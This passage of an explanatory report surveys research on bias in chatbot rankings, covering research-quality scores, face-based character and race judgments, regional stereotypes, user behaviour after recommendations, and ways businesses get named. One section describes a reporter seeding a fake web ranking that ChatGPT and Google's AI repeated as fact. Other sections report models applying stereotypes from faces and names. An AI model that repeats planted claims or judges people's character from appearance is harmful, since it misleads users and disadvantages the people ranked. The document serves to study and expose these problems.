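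Other experiments test whether a model can recognise good research without seeing who wrote it. The United Kingdom periodically has experts grade the research of its university departments, most recently in the Research Excellence Framework (REF) of 2021. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) used up to 200 articles in each of 34 fields, half from the departments with the highest grades and half from those with the lowest. GPT-4o-mini scored each article 30 times from its title and abstract alone, and the study compared the average score with the grade of the department that had submitted the article.

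The model's scores agreed to some extent with the experts' grades in almost every field. The rank correlation was 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, but only 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine. So in most fields a model can partly predict experts' grades without being given the institution's name, which it couldn't do if it relied on prestige alone. Philosophy is the most important exception for the rankings above, because a model that can hardly distinguish the abstracts of the strongest British philosophy departments from those of the weakest is unlikely to have ranked departments by the content of their work.

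There are several reasons to treat the high correlations with caution. Comparing only the best and worst departments makes agreement look stronger than it would across the whole range. The departments' grades are public, so the model may have learned them in training, and it may also have recognised some of the articles. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts in their experiment, the same model identified who really wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone.

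Language models can agree with experts about the quality of research without evaluating it. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores for 58 articles with one department's internal ratings. The correlations were moderate whether the models saw the full text or only the title and abstract. Nobody can check an argument or a statistical analysis from an abstract, so the researchers call the scores guesses. A model might, for example, have learned that certain topics and methods tend to get high grades.

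Such associations can disadvantage people even when the model isn't given their names. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, examined ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 REF articles, again without author information. Articles with a male first author scored slightly higher in most fields. Relative to the experts' grades, ChatGPT's ranking significantly favoured men in 11 of the 34 fields and women in two. The differences were small, and some may have arisen because the experts' grades were available only as departmental averages. Men and women also tend to work on different topics and use different methods, so a model that scores some topics or methods higher can favour one sex without any information about who wrote the articles.

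## Ranking people: friendliness, faces and perceived race

Even an abstract gives a model some of a research article's content to judge, but a photograph doesn't record friendliness, which is how someone treats other people over time. A smile shows how a person looked for a moment, perhaps because the photographer asked for it, and a name shows even less. If a model ranks strangers by friendliness, the order has to come from what its training data associates with people who look like them or have similar names.

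One such association is a *stereotype*, a belief about a group that someone applies to a person for belonging to that group. *Perceived race* is the race that a viewer assigns to someone from cues such as appearance, name or speech. It can differ from the person's ancestry and from how the person identifies, but it is the only one of the three that a model can judge from a photo.

Even a true belief about groups would be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose that friendliness follows a bell curve in two groups, and that the average in one is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average would be friendlier only about 56% of the time, so a model that always ranked that person first would be wrong about 44% of the time.

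Psychologists find that people judge groups largely on *warmth*, which is how friendly and trustworthy a group seems, and *competence*, which is how capable and intelligent it seems. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, take these dimensions from a theory that Susan Fiske and others published in 2002. According to this theory, many stereotypes are mixed, so people may credit a group with one quality and deny it the other. A group can therefore rank high for friendliness and low for ability.

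There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a chatbot sorting a group of people by friendliness along racial lines. The evidence comes from experiments with narrower questions about faces, names and home regions.

### Changing only the face

Photographs of two people usually differ in clothing, lighting and background as well as perceived race, so a preference for one of them is hard to explain. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences. The study used 48 real photographs of people in six occupations, including nurses, lawyers and chief executives. An image model redrew each face as a man and as a woman of each of five perceived races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern), with instructions to leave everything else unchanged.

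The researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to have a higher income, which seemed better educated, and which the model would rather approach. For the last question, the prompt told the model to imagine needing directions on the street and to name the person it would "feel MORE COMFORTABLE approaching". This is close to asking who looks friendlier, although comfort also depends on fear.

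The ten versions of a photograph make 45 pairs, of which 20 differ only in perceived race, five only in gender and 20 in both. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and discarded any pair for which the model refused or switched its answer. The table shows how often the preferred group won, averaged over all pairs of groups, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Question | Pairs discarded | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
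|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 13% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| More education | 9% | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| More comfortable to approach | 35% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

The bottom row is less striking than it looks, because a model that answered at random would score around 57%. With about 30 usable comparisons for each pair of groups, one group gets ahead by luck. The preferences about whom to approach are stronger than chance would produce, but much weaker than those about income.

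The models preferred to approach women and judged men to have higher incomes. In the income comparisons, White men often won and Black women lost to almost everyone. The order of the races for approachability varied by model, and the correlations between models' preferences were between 0.49 and 0.71 on this question, compared with 0.71 to 0.91 on income. The experiment shows that a different face on the same body can change whom a model would ask for directions, but it doesn't support the claim that language models find White faces the most approachable.

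The researchers asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that answered with a common stereotype was therefore following instructions, and might not apply the stereotype when responding to an ordinary request.

Refusals accounted for most of the discarded pairs across the three questions. On the question about approaching someone, the share of usable answers differed between races by about 11%, so the ranking is more complete for some groups than for others. Editing also changed the facial expression in about 12% of the images, which could easily affect who looks approachable, but the preferences barely changed when Chen, Huang and colleagues left those images out.

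In another test, the model read a short biography along with the portrait and suggested a salary. With all occupations combined, perceived race had a significant effect on Llama's figures but not on those of GPT-5 or Gemini. The researchers warn that opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier one for university names, which seemed to matter most when the model had little other information.

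### Character inferred from faces

People form impressions of a stranger's trustworthiness and competence within milliseconds of seeing a photograph, according to research described in *Picturing Perceptions* (2026). In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), Lehr, Lothe and Banaji ran 13 experiments with 7,999 trials to test whether language models form similar impressions.

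Lehr and colleagues used faces from earlier research. Psychologists had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which features went with high ratings, and then altered computer-generated faces step by step to make them look more or less trustworthy or competent. Lehr and colleagues showed a model two versions of one face and counted how often it chose the one that people would tend to rate higher. They treat agreement with people as an error, because studies have found little or no truth in such impressions.

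GPT-4o chose the expected face as more trustworthy in 72.7% of trials. The rate was 97% when the two versions differed most, 68% when they differed moderately and 53%, about chance, when they were most alike. The part of the study closest to friendliness used six related words, including "warm", "helpful" and "aggressive", and GPT-4o chose the expected face for these 73.3% of the time.

When asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.7% of trials. It also agreed with people about monkeys 66% of the time, choosing those with "nice" faces as more trustworthy than those with "mean" ones.

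The researchers repeated two of the experiments on newer models. In one, they asked the models which face looked more competent. In the other, they asked whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to fund and who should manage a retirement portfolio.

| Model | Competence | Hiring, funding and investing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
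| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

All three newer models can reason before they answer, but faces still influenced their recommendations. GPT-5 recommended the more competent-looking person almost every time. These models have since had successors, so the exact figures may be out of date.

Lehr and colleagues estimate from people's ratings of the same faces that a person would choose the expected face as more competent only about 63% of the time. They suggest that the models amplify the human bias. In a separate test, the altered features explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 3.6% of the variation in people's. Part of this gap must arise because fifty ratings from one model resemble fifty ratings from one person, whereas the human ratings came from many people who disagree with each other. Each of those people could be as biased as the model. But uniform ratings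 do a separate harm to the person in the photograph, because someone who makes a poor impression on one employer may do better with the next unless both use the same model.

The study provides no direct evidence about race, because the researchers varied only features linked to trustworthiness or competence. They point out that the faces people rate as more competent also look more masculine, so a preference for competent-looking faces could disadvantage women without any mention of gender. The researchers told the models to go by instinct when unsure, which ordinary users rarely do.

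It isn't clear how models acquire these impressions. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) examines CLIP, an older type of model that learns to match images with text. CLIP models had human-like impressions of faces, and for most attributes the models trained on the largest dataset were the most human-like. Lehr and colleagues think today's chatbots more likely acquired their impressions from ordinary prose, because writers describe people they trust or distrust, and those opinions already reflect the person's face.

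### Race and good looks

The best evidence against a strong racial bias comes from *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs* (Kramer, 2025), which used photographs of real people with neutral expressions, all in grey T-shirts against a white background. *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT agreed with human raters on more than 85% of 360 pairs judged for attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness.

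To test for racial bias, Kramer paired the highest-rated faces of one race with the lowest-rated faces of another. ChatGPT chose the higher-rated face in 58 of 60 pairs, so it didn't simply prefer one race. But the test could detect only an extreme bias. For example, if ChatGPT added a full point to every White face on a seven-point scale, a White face rated 2 would rise to 3 and still lose to a Black face rated 5. Pairs of faces with equal ratings would reveal a much smaller bias. Even then, the human ratings would be an imperfect standard, because the raters may have had racial biases.

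Kramer found a *halo effect*, in which someone who has one good quality seems to have others too. ChatGPT tended to judge more attractive faces as more confident, intelligent and sociable. Dolan reports that in 92.5% of pairs, ChatGPT chose the more attractive face for at least one of these three traits. That figure is weak evidence, because choosing at random for each trait would select the more attractive face at least once in 87.5% of pairs. The results for sociability alone would be a better test of whether good looks raise a person's place in a friendliness ranking.

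Race could affect friendliness rankings indirectly, through a halo effect from beauty. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) examines faces that image generators drew for different racial and national labels. Three automated measures of attractiveness disagreed about which group came first, but all three put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. If a chatbot judged beauty in the same way and then took beauty as a sign of sociability, it would rank Black people lower for friendliness even without a stereotype about how friendly they are. No experiment here tests both steps in one system, so this is only a possibility. It would be consistent with the city neighbourhood results described earlier, in which GPT-4o-mini judged people in whiter or richer areas more beautiful.

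*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) finds that models give higher attractiveness scores than 2,513 human raters did. This would not change a ranking if everyone's score rose by the same amount.

In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) found broader racial differences in five small open models. They used 5,010 photographs and asked about 100 character traits, wording each question in five ways, such as "Does the person look [trait]?" They compared the probability of a "yes" between groups. Every model gave Middle Eastern faces an above-average probability for at least 88% of the negative traits, under at least one wording. The models also associated darker skin with more negative traits and lighter skin with more positive ones.

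The researchers gave each model a bias score from 0 to 100, and all five models scored at least 98. The score counts the traits on which groups differ significantly under any of the five wordings. If the wordings acted as independent tests at the usual 5% level, an unbiased model would score about 23, since 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23. The score doesn't measure how large the differences are. The photographs also varied in background and expression, so the face alone may not explain the differences. The models' answers changed with the wording, which is a good reason not to rely on any one version of a question about friendliness.

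### Warmth and competence in 34 Chinese regions

Di and colleagues asked six models about friendliness directly, but by region instead of race. The models rated the residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four competence traits (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). The models were more recent than those in the face experiments and included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

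No model rated all regions equally friendly. GLM-5.2's highest and lowest friendliness ratings were 2.9 points apart, out of a possible 4, and Claude Sonnet 5's were 1.2 apart. The models ranked the regions in a largely similar order, with an average correlation of 0.76 for warmth and 0.88 for competence. Asking in English instead of Chinese changed the order only moderately.

In all six models, regions with higher warmth ratings tended to have lower competence ratings. The correlation ranged from −0.16 for GPT-5.4, which could be due to chance, to −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and even at −0.56 there are many exceptions. Di and colleagues call the pattern human-like because it matches the mixed stereotypes in Fiske's theory, but they compare the models with the theory, not with a survey of Chinese people.

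The researchers then had the models choose between two people who were identical except for their home region. Some of these choices concerned education or work, and three concerned romance, cooperation and trust. The table shows how ratings and choices correlated with wealth across the 31 mainland regions, averaged over the six models.

| Indicator | Warmth ratings | Competence ratings | Choices about romance, cooperation and trust |
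|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the regional economy | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Disposable income per person | −0.31 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The models rated people from richer regions as slightly less warm, yet tended to choose them as partners and as people to trust. Wealth, or the competence that the models associate with it, seems to have influenced these choices more than warmth did. A person from a poorer region could therefore rank near the top of a list of friendly people and still not be chosen when a user asks the model whom to work with.

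The choices also differed more sharply than the ratings. Claude Sonnet 5 varied its ratings the least of the six models, but when it had to choose, it was one of the two that distinguished most between regions. On several tasks, it always chose the person from one region and never the person from another. A slight preference can decide every comparison, as with the forced rankings of countries.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still applying it

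This gap between ratings and choices resembles an earlier finding by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. On a standard test of bias, GPT-4 was asked questions such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, without the information needed to decide. It correctly answered that there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

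The researchers then tested GPT-4 and seven other models less directly. In a word test, the model received a list of words and had to assign each to one of two groups. The score was

bias = N(a, Xₐ) / N(a) + N(b, X_b) / N(b) − 1

where N(a) is the number of words the model assigned to group a, and N(a, Xₐ) is the number of those that fit the stereotype of group a. The terms for group b work the same way. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 assigned eight pleasant words, including "joyful", to "white" and eight unpleasant ones, including "nasty", to "black", which gives 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. In another, five of the seven school subjects it gave to girls were arts or humanities and five of the seven it gave to boys were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

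The result for "black" and "white" may exaggerate racial bias, because English also uses "black" in unpleasant phrases such as "black mood" that don't refer to people. The models associated African and Arab names with negative words less strongly than they did the word "black", and showed no such bias against Asian or Hispanic names. In the scoring of applicants described earlier, changing John Smith to a Hispanic or Arab name made no significant difference.

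Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions that didn't look like tests of prejudice. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. But when asked to assign Julia and Ben a workshop each, one on weddings and one on management, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings. It was also more likely to invite Jewish friends to a religious service and Christian friends to a party. Across the eight models, decisions followed the stereotype more often than chance for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

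Comparing two people seems to be an important part of the effect. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time. It recommended science for a female student 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. That small difference would barely matter to a student who asked only about science, but it could determine who got which subject if two students had to divide them. Ranking people by friendliness consists entirely of such comparisons.

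Mahzarin Banaji, who co-wrote the face study, compares this to human psychology in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*. Banaji describes models as having a less accessible system with "a more publicly expressible, consciously reportable, explicit system" on top. Bai and colleagues are more cautious, and warn against equating their scores with unconscious bias in people. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to reject statements that sound prejudiced, while a choice about workshops sounds harmless. The same explanation would fit a finding about dialect that Gupta describes in *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*. Models tended to praise Black people when asked about them, but judged people harshly for writing in African American English.

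### Refusing to rank people

Refusal is the most obvious safeguard, but an informal test of two older models shows that it can be unreliable. The GDELT Project's *Gender & Race In LMMs* describes showing GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a collage of six doctors and asking for a ranking by how competent they looked. GPT-4 refused, saying that appearance doesn't determine professional ability. Gemini called the task difficult and subjective but still ranked all six.

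Gemini's ranking was fairly mixed by gender and race, but its explanations were less balanced. They included "friendly and approachable smile" for one woman and "slightly nervous or uncomfortable" for another. The GDELT Project identifies them as a White woman and a Hispanic woman, both smiling in the same pose. That identification is uncertain because the positions Gemini gave don't match the collage's layout.

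GPT-4 no longer refused when it was asked instead what emotions the photographs conveyed. It described two of the three men with words like confidence or composure, and all three women with words like warmth, friendliness and joyfulness. When the models were asked which of six pictured chief executives conveyed leadership, this time it was Gemini that refused, while GPT-4 answered that all six did. These are single conversations with models that are now long out of date, but they show that a refusal may depend more on the phrasing than on whether the picture contains any evidence.

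Later experiments have the same problem. Models discarded or refused far more comparisons about whom to approach than about who earns more, although a face is no better evidence of income than of approachability. Lehr and colleagues tested a larger set of accusations and kept only those GPT-4o would answer, which still included murder. In Bai and colleagues' study, models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word tests.

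Models may be less likely to refuse flattering questions about people than insulting ones. In the audit of places, ties and refusals were most common on insulting questions, and GPT-4o applied stereotypes about faces more consistently to positive traits than to negative ones (80% of trials against 72%). A model may well name the friendliest person in a group because the request sounds kind. But a full friendliness ranking also identifies the least friendly person, which the model might have refused to do if asked directly.

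There is a strong case for refusing when the user wants to know what the people in a picture are like. The model has no evidence of their character, they can't object, and a numbered list looks like the result of an assessment. The user loses nothing by the refusal, since they couldn't have learned anything about character from the ranking.

Models should answer some requests that look similar. For example, someone choosing a profile photo may ask which of five pictures of themselves looks friendliest. This question is about the impression a picture makes, so the model's agreement with human raters is useful, although it is a fault when the model judges character. Researchers also need models to answer some questions about stereotypes. If a model always declined, its biases would be harder to find but could still affect its other answers.

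A blanket refusal would also not cover the requests that matter most in practice. Someone planning an event could upload photographs of the staff and ask who should greet the guests and who should handle the accounts. The user hasn't asked about friendliness or race, but the model would have to rank the staff on warmth and competence to answer. It could instead ask what experience each person has.

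## Whether users follow the lists, and who tries to get onto them

A biased ranking of restaurants, universities or colleagues does most of its harm when people act on it. Warnings about chatbots' lists often combine three claims: that people consult the lists, that they follow them, and that the resulting visits and reviews make later lists more biased. There is good evidence that people consult the lists and fair evidence that some act on them, but the feedback loop is still mostly theoretical.

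### How many people ask

In the summer of 2025, 8% of UK adults said they had used AI for holiday ideas, up from 4% a year earlier, according to ABTA's *AI on the march* (2025). ABTA, a trade association for travel agents, surveyed 2,001 people. Far more had used internet searches (48%), friends and family (41%) or holiday brochures (25%).

Other surveys give much higher figures. Hospitality Net's *UK Travelers Lead Europe in Using AI and Social Media* reports that 35% of UK travellers use ChatGPT. PhocusWire reports that 56% of active US travellers had used AI for at least one trip in the past 12 months, up from 33% in the first half of 2025. The surveys differ in date, country and what they count. ABTA asked where people got their ideas, whereas the American figure includes booking and help during the trip, so it presumably includes people who only used a chatbot to translate a menu.

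The surveys all show that use is growing quickly. AARP (2026) found that it doubled from 8% to 16% in a year among Americans aged 50 and over. Hospitality Today's *AI travel planning accelerates across Europe* (2025) reports a rise from 10% to 18% between 2024 and 2025.

Many travellers still check other sources. Half of the Americans surveyed use search engines and click through to websites after seeing AI results, according to TechCentral.ie's *More than half of US travellers use AI* (2026). Euronews' *Travellers use AI to check room rates, not for planning itineraries* (2026) reports that only 44% of travellers are comfortable letting AI plan their holidays.

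There is less evidence on university choice. People who work in university marketing say that applicants increasingly ask chatbots where to study. This is plausible, but the two accounts discussed below don't include figures for how many do.

### What people do after a recommendation

Surveys asking people whether they followed a chatbot's advice have conflicting results. Hospitality Net's *New Data Shows How Travelers Are Using AI* reports that 78% of AI users had booked travel mainly because of an AI recommendation. That figure comes from a survey of 300 people by the company TakeUp, of whom 38% had used AI, so it represents about 90 people. Greetwell found that far fewer travellers book with AI than ask it for advice. In its survey, 55% of those who had used or tried AI for travel had received at least one faulty recommendation, and 16% had been sent to a place, tour or activity that didn't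 exist.

Records of what people did are better evidence than what they remember doing. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers looked for cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it. They then compared that person's behaviour over the next seven days with their behaviour in earlier weeks.

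| Action within seven days | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| Visited a shop's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.3 points |

For every 100 recommendations, about four more people searched for the brand and one more looked at it in an online shop. Most people did neither. Similar brands that the same answers left out gained at most 0.6 points on any measure, so a general interest in, say, running watches can't explain the rise. But someone already leaning towards a Garmin might have steered the conversation there, and Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomised experiment could rule this out. They also couldn't observe purchases. Both work at Scrunch AI, which produces analyses of this kind, and they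 withheld the size of the panel as commercially sensitive.

The effect was no larger for less familiar brands, and the order in which an assistant mentioned brands made no reliable difference. But the researchers had chosen widely recognised brands, so they could not test how a recommendation affects an obscure one.

Research on older recommendation systems makes it more plausible that language models' recommendations affect businesses' revenue. Pitenin cites a 2016 study by Michael Luca in which an extra star on Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%, but only for independent restaurants.

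The wording of a recommendation can also influence choices. In two randomised studies with 529 participants, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) varied how an AI-written explanation described an option's sustainability. Simply stating that the option was sustainable had no effect. Describing the good consequences, or saying that other people chose such options, roughly doubled the odds of participants choosing the sustainable one. Chatbots differ in how they word their advice. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. Neither paper tested whether "I would buy this one" sells more than a neutral list.

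### A simple model of the feedback loop

If people follow the lists, popular places could become still more popular. A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that each new visitor to a city chooses place i with probability

P(i) = n(i)^g / Σ n(j)^g

where n(i) is the number of past visits to place i, the sum covers all the places, and g measures how strongly visitors follow the crowd. At g = 0, they ignore past visits and choose at random. The table follows two equally good places that start with 60 and 40 visits.

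| g | Chance that the next visitor picks the leader | Leader's share after 1,000 visits | After 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 89% | 99% |

The last two columns leave out chance, which matters most at the beginning. If two equally good cafés start with one visit each and g = 1, the first café's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The share that emerges from the early visits then persists. When g is above 1, one café ends up with nearly all the visits, and luck can still determine which one.

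The effect of a "best of" list on g depends on how the model chooses. Its followers behave as if g = 1 if it recommends one sight at random in proportion to past visits, and as if g were infinite if it always recommends the most visited sight. The sharpening described earlier, which raises probabilities to a power γ, would make g equal to γ if the training text mentioned places in proportion to their visits.

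A list of several names doesn't correspond to any single value of g. In the invented city of ten sights, the model always names A, B and C. If users who follow the list split evenly among the three, A loses its lead over the other two, as if g were 0. The seven sights left off the list get no visits from these users, as if g were infinite.

Suppose that 10% of visitors follow this list and the rest choose sights in the same proportions as all visitors did the year before. After one year, A's share of visits falls from 50% to 48%, C's rises from 10% to 12%, and the combined share of the seven unlisted sights falls from 20% to 18%. If the list never changes, the unlisted sights' share halves in about seven years and keeps shrinking, because nobody in this model judges a sight on its merits. The loop is much slower if visitors give equal weight to all past visits. The unlisted sights' share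 would then halve only after the city's total number of visits had grown about a thousandfold.

Researchers could estimate g by comparing past and new visits. If a sight with twice as many past visits as another also gets twice as many new ones, g appears to be 1, and if it gets four times as many, g appears to be 2. Visitor counts alone would be misleading, though, because a better sight attracts more people in both periods even if nobody follows the crowd. A chatbot's developer could avoid this problem by randomly varying which of several similar sights appear in answers, then comparing visits using booking or phone location data. Testing the whole loop would also require checking whether the extra visits led to more reviews and articles, and whether the next model named those sights more often.

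The studies discussed here don't go that far, and Chen and colleagues' restaurant simulation stops after one round. The closest real data are about visits to websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) finds that visits from ChatGPT to other sites are less concentrated overall than visits from Google. But among households that followed at least five links in a week, each household's visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated than its visits from Google. Different households seem to concentrate on different sites, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots send everyone to the same few places, at least online.

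### Do chatbots worsen overtourism?

Mellors (2025), in *How to use AI to guide your holiday plans*, argues that AI "risks intensifying overtourism". ChatGPT names famous destinations unless users ask for something else, and more people are using it to plan trips. Both facts are well supported. Mellors infers from them that chatbots will add to the pressure on places such as Venice and Mallorca, but gives no visitor data.

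Guidebooks, search engines and friends also recommend Venice, so chatbots make crowding worse only if they send more people to crowded places than these sources would. Past crowding is also poor evidence that chatbots contribute to the problem. Venice was already crowded enough to begin charging day-trippers in 2024, when only about 4% of people in the UK used AI for holiday ideas, according to ABTA.

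Travel trends don't settle the question either. ABTA found little change in British holidaymakers' favourite destinations in the year that AI use doubled, with Spain still first. That could mean chatbots have had no effect, or that they recommend the places people already liked. The European Travel Commission's report on travel within Europe (2026) found that the share of respondents interested in less popular destinations had risen to 41%, but people who say they are interested may still visit the popular ones.

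The effect can also differ between places in the same city. In the ten-sight example, which has 10 million visits a year, A, the most crowded sight, loses about 170,000 visits because of the list, while C gains about 230,000, an increase of 23%. Whether overtourism gets worse depends on how well C can handle the extra visitors, which could be harder for a small "hidden gem" than for a famous square.

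### How universities and businesses try to get named

Malthouse and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no equivalent of a shop shelf, where suppliers can see how their products are placed. Organisations that want to know their position have to ask the chatbot many questions and count the answers.

On 3 November 2025, the University of St Andrews tested its visibility in ChatGPT-5's answers by asking more than 3,000 questions in 67 categories, such as which UK university has the best sports facilities (Mullen, 2025, *How visible is St Andrews in AI conversations?*). St Andrews scored 1 if the answer named it as the best, 0.5 if it was one of several good choices, and 0 if it was missing. It did well in finance, film studies and marine biology, and came third for business and sixth for computer science. ChatGPT didn't mention it for data science, Chinese studies, art or music. It also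 did well on student wellbeing and overall experience, but not on prestige.

The scoring is crude because, as Mullen describes it, a university gets 0.5 whether it is one of three suggestions or one of 20. St Andrews also asked each question only once, although averaging over a category makes this less of a problem. Mullen treats the low scores as "opportunities to enhance representation", but doesn't say whether leaving St Andrews out was a mistake in any of those subjects.

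Bann, who works for an advertising agency, gives more specific advice in *AI visibility is reshaping how students discover universities*. Bann tells universities to describe their courses clearly and to give the same details on their own sites and on student portals such as UCAS, the UK's admissions service. Bann also asserts, without giving data, that well-known universities benefit from a feedback loop. A commenter asked whether rewriting webpages would reduce the bias at all. Following the advice could make language models' answers more accurate, but it wouldn't tell a student which course is better.

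Businesses call efforts to appear in AI answers *generative engine optimisation*, by analogy with search engine optimisation. A 2024 study reviewed by Pitenin found that adding citations, statistics and authoritative phrasing to a page raised its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%. A later review found that this figure applies only to pages the system has already retrieved. Other researchers used specially optimised text to make a rarely recommended product a model's top recommendation.

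### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, describes a simpler trick that worked in early 2026 in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. The article cited an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first, ahead of some fictional reporters and some real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact.

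Germain did the same with an article about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping. The interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers, so the result doesn't depend only on Germain's account.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anybody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, which makes the subject easy to dominate. The test shows that a chatbot with web search may accept a single unreliable page when no other source covers the question, but not that a blog post could push the Colosseum off a list of Roman sights. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming first place in a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. By then, the BBC's article and several blog posts had repeated the original ranking. Germain thinks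 this is why the chatbot kept naming him, even though the BBC's article said the claim was false.

Companies use the same method on more important subjects, and Germain found manipulated answers about health and personal finance. Germain also mentions a study in which, in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited "best" lists that companies had published with themselves in first place. PPC Land reports that people in the search industry had noticed such lists in Google's AI answers by May 2025.

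*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI responses, though Google says this only clarifies existing rules. Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional 'best of' listicles* describes several software companies that had ranked themselves first and then lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility. This suggests a crackdown, but the companies may have lost visibility for other reasons.

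### Help for the obscure, or for those who can pay?

Germain's trick cost almost nothing, so in principle anyone could use it. An honest version could help a little-known business appear in answers to narrow requests. If only one café in a district serves gluten-free breakfasts and its website says so, a chatbot that searches the web could reasonably recommend it. In Bali, venues with their own website and listed prices were more likely to be recommended, and a small café can manage both.

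Broad requests for "the best" are harder to influence, because many pages already compete to answer them. In Bali, reviews and mentions on other websites were also associated with better odds of being listed, and large or well-funded businesses can get such coverage more easily. Better wording doesn't help a page that the search never finds, and not being found was the main obstacle for specialist brands in Jack and colleagues' study. Pitenin also cites research that tracked brands across 100,000 prompts and found smaller ones at a disadvantage.

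None of this shows what would happen if an obscure business followed the advice. To find out, researchers could build websites for a random half of the Balinese cafés that no assistant recommended, and see whether assistants began to name those cafés more often than the rest. Even a positive result would apply mainly to the first cafés to get websites, because assistants typically name three to eight venues per answer and would still leave out most cafés if every one had a good website.

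## What reduces these biases, and at what cost

A café can build a website, but it can't change how a chatbot chooses among the cafés it finds. Users can influence that choice by rewording their requests, and developers can influence it by training the model or re-ranking its answers. Each of these remedies has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or extra time.

### Changing the request

The easiest remedy is to state the criterion. "The best sights in Rome for someone who loves baroque painting and has already seen the Colosseum" leaves the model much less to fill in than "the best sights in Rome". The extra words change which continuations are likely, giving text about painting more weight relative to general text about Rome. In Drápela's Czech experiment, asking for quieter places replaced nearly all of GPT-4o's usual recommendations, but the average error rate of four models nearly doubled.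 Models can also ignore a stated criterion, as GPT-4 did when it put Harvard first for a student-centred MBA.

Users can also ask which standard the model applied, but the model writes its answer after the list, so the answer may be a plausible justification rather than the real reason for the order. Asking for the criteria first, correcting them, and then asking for the list is probably better, because the model then writes the list as a continuation of the corrected criteria. None of the experiments discussed here tests this directly. The closest evidence is that Llama-3.3-70B favoured the Global North somewhat less when it could write out its reasons before choosing.

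If users supply the candidates, the model can't omit or invent any, though it may still have little information about some of them. The order of the list can still affect the choice. With ten hotels, a user can put each one in every position once by making ten requests and moving the first hotel to the end of the list after each request. The user then counts how often each hotel wins. A model that always picks whichever hotel is listed first will choose each one once, so the count will show no preference among them. This takes ten times as many requests and doesn't remove every effect of order, since each hotel mostly keeps the same neighbours.

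### Asking for more answers

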